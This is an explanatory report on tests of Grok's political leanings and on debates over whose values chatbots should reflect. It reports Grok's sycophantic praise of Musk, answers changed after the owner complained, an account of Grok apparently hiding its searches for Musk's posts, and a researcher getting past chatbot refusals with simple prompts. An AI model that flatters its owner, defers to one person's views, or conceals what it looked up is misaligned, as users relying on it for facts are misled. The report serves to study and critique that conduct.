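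Grok's searches returned nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia along with conservative ones. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent, and X in 41 percent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for health care and abortion. Grok was more balanced in one respect, since it more often looked up both candidates, while GPT sometimes did not look up the Republican at all.

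Parikh then tested the models on 30 races without search, giving them the candidates' names. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 races, picked the Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok refused in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights," but that for Grok "it really is the search pattern."

Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов*, objects that 30 races are too few to establish the cause. Convovo has since published a run of all 479 races, which settles the question of sample size. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. But the researchers had both switched off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, and either change could have made Grok more cautious.

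Refusing to answer isn't the same as having no preference. Grok also writes its own search terms, so its search results aren't independent of it. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify a lean they already had, which would make it unlikely that Grok's lean comes from search alone. The safer conclusion is that Grok needed search to produce its Republican picks, but that doesn't explain why it searched for crime and immigration.

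The hidden text that Convovo found in Grok's queries may be the cause, though it may also be routine. It came to about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request, and the researchers could not remove it. If the same text was present when search was off, it wasn't enough by itself to make Grok recommend Republicans, but it could still have influenced how Grok searched. TechCrunch, which first reported the study, received no response from SpaceXAI before publication.

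OpenAI objected that the API "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. That is a fair point about what voters see, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer Convovo's question. But Parikh said he later got around the refusals with simple prompts and received largely the same recommendations. Developers also build products on the API, and people who use those products may never learn which model is answering. Still, few people would phrase the question as Convovo did.

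Grok's sources looked different when it was asked a more natural question. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races, every day for the 18 days before the election. The news outlet Grok relied on most was the *New York Times*, which runs counter to Musk's advice on legacy media. This doesn't contradict Convovo, because voter guides aren't news outlets and citing a source isn't the same as making a recommendation. But it suggests that Grok's use of conservative sources in the Convovo test was related to being ordered to pick a side.

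A study of Japan's general election in February 2026 also found that sources affect which party a model recommends. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly steered left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could access, according to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center. A party preference that appears only with search may therefore come partly from what is available online, and not from any decision by the company.

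### Favor toward Musk himself

Whether Grok leans right is a separate question from whether it favors Musk, and for a while it seemed not to favor him. In January 2025, when users asked whether Musk was a good person, Grok said he wasn't, citing the spread of misinformation and labor practices at his companies (Morris, 2025, *Is Elon Musk a good person?*).

In November 2025 Grok praised Musk excessively on X. It wrote that he was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and that he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. It also said it would have picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* collects these and other examples, including the claim that Musk would make a better communist than Stalin.

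Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting," meaning that users had worded their questions to get bad answers. This is believable for some of the posts. People who asked how Musk compares with Stalin as a communist probably weren't serious, and once users saw the pattern, they competed to produce the most ridiculous example.

But it doesn't explain why the trick worked. One user asked, "who is the single greatest person in modern history," and Grok named Musk. The question isn't manipulative and doesn't mention him. The praise also began within days of an update to Grok 4.1, which suggests something changed in the model or its instructions. Musk didn't explain either point. Posts containing the praise disappeared from X, and xAI answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies."

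The July rule against taking opinions from Musk did little to prevent the flattery, because Grok could flatter him without looking up what he thinks. It is not known whether new training or a new instruction caused the flattery, or how often Grok praised Musk when users weren't trying to get it to.

Promptfoo ran the only large test that measured Grok's treatment of Musk, but misread the result. It reported that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model was, because Grok's average score fell from 0.655 overall to 0.514 on topics related to Musk and X. But the scale measures political leaning, not approval, and the lower score means that Grok's answers on these topics were further to the right. Since criticism of big companies usually counts as left-wing, the drop could just as well mean that Grok was kinder to Musk's companies. To find out, someone would have to score the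 answers again for approval.

### Why the results differ

The tests cover several generations of Grok, from the models available in early 2025 to Grok 4.7, and xAI may have changed the training between any two of them. The current model could therefore lean right even if Grok 4 or 4.3 tested left of center. Convovo's run without search doesn't show whether it does, because Grok mostly refused to answer.

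The form of the question matters too. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models leaned center-left on abstract political questionnaires but not on concrete decisions in Swiss referendums. Grok and the French model Mistral voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whether the left or the right proposed them. Grok would therefore look conservative in a test with mostly left-wing proposals and left-wing in a test with mostly right-wing ones.

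With these caveats, the evidence suggests that Grok's weights, at least up to version 4.3, made it lean mildly left, much like its competitors. xAI's prompts pushed many answers to the right in the summer of 2025. Search, combined with an instruction to choose, produced the Republican picks of 2026. Of these three effects, the evidence is strongest for that of the prompts, because only the *Times* changed one thing at a time.

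Most of these tests can't distinguish agreement with Musk from ordinary conservatism. He gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, so a model that copied his preferences and one that simply leaned Republican would have given Convovo much the same answers. The left-leaning answers that the *Post* and the Stanford and Dartmouth team recorded are evidence that Grok doesn't follow Musk on everything. The strongest signs of deference are narrower. Grok's answer on political violence changed after Musk complained, and Grok praised him in November 2025. A better test would use issues on which Musk and most Republicans disagree.

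## Whose values a chatbot should reflect

Measuring Grok's slant doesn't resolve who should choose it. Three questions from the earlier tests are concrete examples of that dispute: which side has been more violent since 2016, whom one should support in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and whom Grok itself supports.

Hall told Schaul that a chatbot can simply answer a question like "What is the speed of light?" With most political questions, he said, you start from the facts and then "add your values on top of them."

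The violence question is almost entirely factual. Choosing the years and definitions takes judgment, but the rest is counting, and the counts support Grok's answer of June 2025. Casualty figures, law and history are all relevant to the conflict question, but two people who agree on all of them can still disagree about how to weigh security against self-determination.

The third question is about Grok, and the accurate answer is "nobody" if a model like Grok "cannot respond with opinions," as Ringer put it in the Associated Press story carried by The Journal. If training did give Grok a leaning, Musk's posts still wouldn't reveal it, because they only show what Musk supports.

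### The case against the owner

Critics argue that a user who asks Grok to check a claim against the evidence may be checking it against Musk's opinion. They say that xAI markets Grok as a guide to truth and people on X use it to check facts, but Musk can have its answers changed, and some have changed after he complained.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* that people increasingly treat AI tools as objective. He doubted that Grok would turn anyone into a Nazi, but thought it could shift what people accept as reasonable. He also asked who decides what counts as "biased media" or "well substantiated," terms used in xAI's July prompt. Patrick Murphy, a technology executive and former Biden appointee, told Fortune (2025) that a tool like Grok could "sway public opinion, or help mobilize voters."

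The number of people this affects is uncertain. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall et al.) estimates that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics. But in a Pew survey cited in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), only 8 percent say they use chatbots for election information. Neither figure is about Grok or includes people who only read its public replies on X.

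Musk also has less control over Grok than the argument implies. A source told CNN that his advisers had warned him Grok "can't just be molded" to his point of view, and that he understood this (Gold, in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*). Musk described a similar problem in July 2025, after a user complained that the new Grok accepted that humans are changing the climate, that Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that right-wing extremists commit more political violence than left-wing groups. Musk replied that he was trying to make Grok less of a "woke libtard cuck" but that it flipped too easily to "mechahitler."

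In Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), Masnick takes this as an admission that Musk considers accurate statements left-wing ideology. All three statements are accurate, and Musk treated the complaint as a problem to fix, though his reply doesn't prove that he rejects all three. The critics don't need to show that he gets the answers he wants, because an owner's failed attempts to steer a chatbot can still mislead people.

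Masnick overreaches when he calls the searches for Musk's posts "deliberate deception." He relies on the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who noticed Grok trying to hide the searches. In Willison's run, Grok displayed them, and nobody has shown that xAI meant to deceive anyone.

Nick Frosst, a cofounder of the AI company Cohere, has a more practical objection. He told CNN that Musk's approach would produce "a worse model for users, unless they happen to believe everything he believes." Frosst competes with xAI, but some evidence supports him. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of Arya, Gab's conservative model, which gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of 80 questions when asked each one three times. Arya also garbled "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly," though poor engineering could explain these problems as well as ideology could.

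### Musk's politics or anyone's control

Some of this criticism would disappear if Musk were a Democrat, but Masnick's main objection would remain, because he opposes giving such control to any single entity, "whether it's a person, a company, or a government."

One way to separate the two complaints is to imagine that users had found an instruction in ChatGPT's prompt to ignore sources critical of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman or Joe Biden. Anyone who would object to that instruction but not to xAI's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, or the reverse, is objecting to the politics.

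Vice President JD Vance argued on December 1, 2026, that the makers of nearly every powerful model are "extremely progressive" and will build their worldview into every answer. He asked of the machines, "who do they answer to?" He allowed for "the possible exception of Elon Musk" (Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026)). Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had exempted "the one guy who's been caught doing it."

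Molloy is more convincing here. Vance asks a good question, but it applies to Musk at least as much as to anyone else. As an example, Vance said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. According to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, news outlets repeated the claim without further detail, so it is hard to tell what happened or whether Anthropic's values had anything to do with it.

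The worry about a single owner also applies to Grokipedia, which Musk created with Grok as a rival to the volunteer-written Wikipedia. Prospect (2025) complained that Grokipedia blurs established knowledge into "one opaque voice" and leaves Musk to define neutrality. Wikipedia's volunteers may be biased too, but none of them can settle an entry alone.

### What can be said for xAI

The best defense begins with the training text. Brookings notes that a plurality of it comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia, which conservatives often accuse of bias. Most rival models also test left of center. Krugman's *The Road to MechaHitler* quotes a speech in which Vance said there was "a fundamental element of truth" in calling AI a left-leaning technology. If the training text leans left, a company that doesn't adjust its model preserves that lean, and a push to the right might bring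 some answers closer to the truth.

Reliance on left-leaning sources is a good reason to check a model's answers for errors, but it doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong. When those sources are right, "correcting" the model makes it less accurate. xAI would need evidence that the old answer was wrong, and Musk offered none when he called Grok's answer on political violence false.

Defenders can also point out that every developer makes such choices when it selects training data, pays people to score answers and writes the standing instructions. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that the data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people. Masnick concedes that no system is free of bias. This is a good reply to the complaint that Grok has values at all, but it doesn't make every way of choosing them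 acceptable.

Finally, a private company may sell a product with a viewpoint. Hall notes that in 1870 almost 90 percent of urban daily newspapers covering politics advertised a party affiliation. Their readers knew what they were buying, as do people who choose Arya, which Gab openly calls conservative. David Evan Harris, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that a long fight was beginning over whether AI must be factual or its makers may "simply tip the scales." An openly partisan product that gets the facts right is a compromise between the two.

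xAI's own advertising is less clear. In March 2026 a spokesperson called Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence" and promised "unfiltered, evidence-based answers" (Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). "Non-woke" gives buyers some notice of a viewpoint, while "evidence-based" suggests there isn't one.

And xAI has given up part of this defense. In July 2025 it said that adopting Musk's public positions was not its policy for a truth-seeking AI, and it told Grok to rely on independent analysis. It could instead have said that Grok was meant to reflect Musk's opinions.

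That statement covers what Grok looks up, not Musk having an answer changed because he dislikes it. But if Grok shouldn't take an opinion from Musk's posts, it is hard to see why xAI should write the same opinion into the prompt at his request. Evidence that the new answer is true would be a good reason to make the change, whether or not Musk wanted it.

Of the three questions, the defense works best on the one about the conflict, where Grok can reflect a declared viewpoint without saying anything false. It fails on the one about violence unless xAI can produce better counts. xAI's own statement rules out Musk's answer to the question of whom Grok supports.

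### Presenting both sides

A company could instead have its chatbot set out the main arguments and leave the choice to the user. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

Brookings, citing other Stanford research, says users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. This is partly consistent with Hall's study, in which Republicans rated right-slanted answers more highly than other participants did, and Democrats did the same for left-slanted ones, but both groups preferred unslanted answers. People may behave differently when they choose an app than when they rate answers for a survey.

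Budak replies that "neutrality is only one of the values that we actually care about." She worries more about harm, particularly to vulnerable people. In the *Post*'s test, Gemini presented both sides even on whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Many scholars also argue that a middle position is itself a position and tends to help the stronger side.

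Hall thinks a model should set out the perspectives when values are in dispute, but state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and instead of answering, it left each individual to decide.

That rule gives sensible results for all three questions. Grok would give the count on violence and the definitions behind it, set out the arguments on the conflict, and decline to say which side it supports. But someone still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Musk also treated the violence question as factual, but said Grok had the facts wrong.

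### Letting users choose

Masnick proposes letting users pick their own values, sources and filters. Altman took a similar view in 2023. He said that OpenAI would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the real solution was personalization because people mean different things by "neutral."

Letting users choose the values behind an answer suits the conflict question. One user could ask for an answer that puts civilian lives first and another for one that puts national security first, and each would know what they were getting. On the question about violence, users could reasonably choose the years or the definition, but not the number of deaths. If Grok supported whomever the user selected, it would only be repeating the user's opinion.

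A reader commenting under Masnick's July 9 article objected that user control means "bringing your own bias," and pointed out that people were already choosing Grok when they had alternatives. Choosing a chatbot's sources doesn't reliably change its slant. Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets in the Brookings test and still scored as liberal. Parikh, who led the Convovo study, warns that a model's implicit values may also show up in its answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. A user who has set a few preferences could easily miss them there.

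Personalization could also leave people without a common reference point. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* makes the case that AI could help reconstruct a shared reality, and compares it to the printing press, which made standardized laws and records possible. AI is less likely to do this if each person's chatbot draws on different sources.

Some of Masnick's readers would therefore keep the large systems. Nick Heer, writing in *Grok Shows How Centralized Tech Can Be Manipulated* on Pixel Envy, was only "half compelled" by Masnick's argument. *Bias in centralized AI* (2025) agrees with Heer and calls for oversight of centralized AI. But someone would still have to write the standard that an overseer applies.

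### Published statements of values

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec for its own models and revised it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls it a "public description of how we want our models to behave." OpenAI now bases it on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

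Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is Claude's constitution. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what people "really" want, or what society should choose, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment."

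OpenAI has much the same authority over its models as Musk had over Grok when he promised to fix an answer by morning. OpenAI alone writes the Model Spec, the only source of the instructions that outrank all others. In October it cut back the passages on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake. Users had no vote on that change, and Grok's users had no vote on how it should answer questions about what threatens Western civilization.

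The difference in procedure matters, though, because a company that publishes a general rule in advance gives outsiders something to check its answers against, including answers its chief executive dislikes. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should "assume an objective point of view," so a reader who gets a one-sided answer about the conflict can cite that rule. Musk made his promise because he disliked one answer, and he stated no rule. xAI has published general rules too, including the one about independent analysis, so one company can use both methods, but this becomes a problem when the owner can bypass the rules.

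A document may also not match how the product behaves. OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in real use show detectable political bias. In the *Post*'s test three months later, most of its model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

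Both figures could be right, because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one response in a thousand concerned a contested policy and one in 20 of those was slanted, the overall rate would be 0.005 percent. But that rate would be a poor measure of slant in the political answers. OpenAI produced the low figure itself, and Hall objects to companies grading themselves in this way, partly because AI models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He wants outside organizations to verify what companies say about their models, without imposing one view of the truth on all of them.

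### Government standards

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality," but does not restrict what companies sell to other customers. Brookings points out that the order defines ideological bias broadly, to include concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism."

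A government is entitled to set standards for what it buys, and few would object to requiring AI to be truthful. But the order rules out certain ideas in the name of neutrality, so a model could fail for explaining research on unconscious bias. Hall adds that the administration hasn't said how to measure ideological bias or avoid censorship. Democrats feared that the order would push AI to the right, though Brookings's tests found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved right.

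The Fairness Doctrine is an older American precedent. From 1949 to 1987, it required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Critics said many stations responded by avoiding controversy. A chatbot company could do the same by having its model refuse every political question, even those that have an answer, such as the one about violence.

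Control of government standards also passes from one administration to the next. Vance said in his December speech that unless Congress passes free-speech protections for AI, the next Democratic president will preside over the worst censorship in American history. That is a reason to be wary of letting any administration, including the one he serves in, decide what counts as neutral.

Read literally, the order also gives a reason to object to government use of Grok, because it calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and in July 2025 Grok was looking up Musk's opinions. In early 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a post on X compared chatbots' answers to the yes-or-no question of whether Trump was right to authorize the strike. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Gemini and Claude answered that the matter was too nuanced for a yes or no. Katie Miller, a podcast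 host and former adviser to Musk's cost-cutting team in the government, wrote that such answers made it clear which AI the military should use.

Grok's "yes" and ChatGPT's "no" both count against them under the order's standard, because whether the strike was right depends partly on values. An agency that picks the model whose answer matches the president's view is not buying a neutral tool. An agency that writes its own instructions may get more balanced answers than users of the public app. But it would still depend on a supplier whose owner has had answers changed because he disliked them, so it would be wise to require notice of any change and repeat its own tests afterward.
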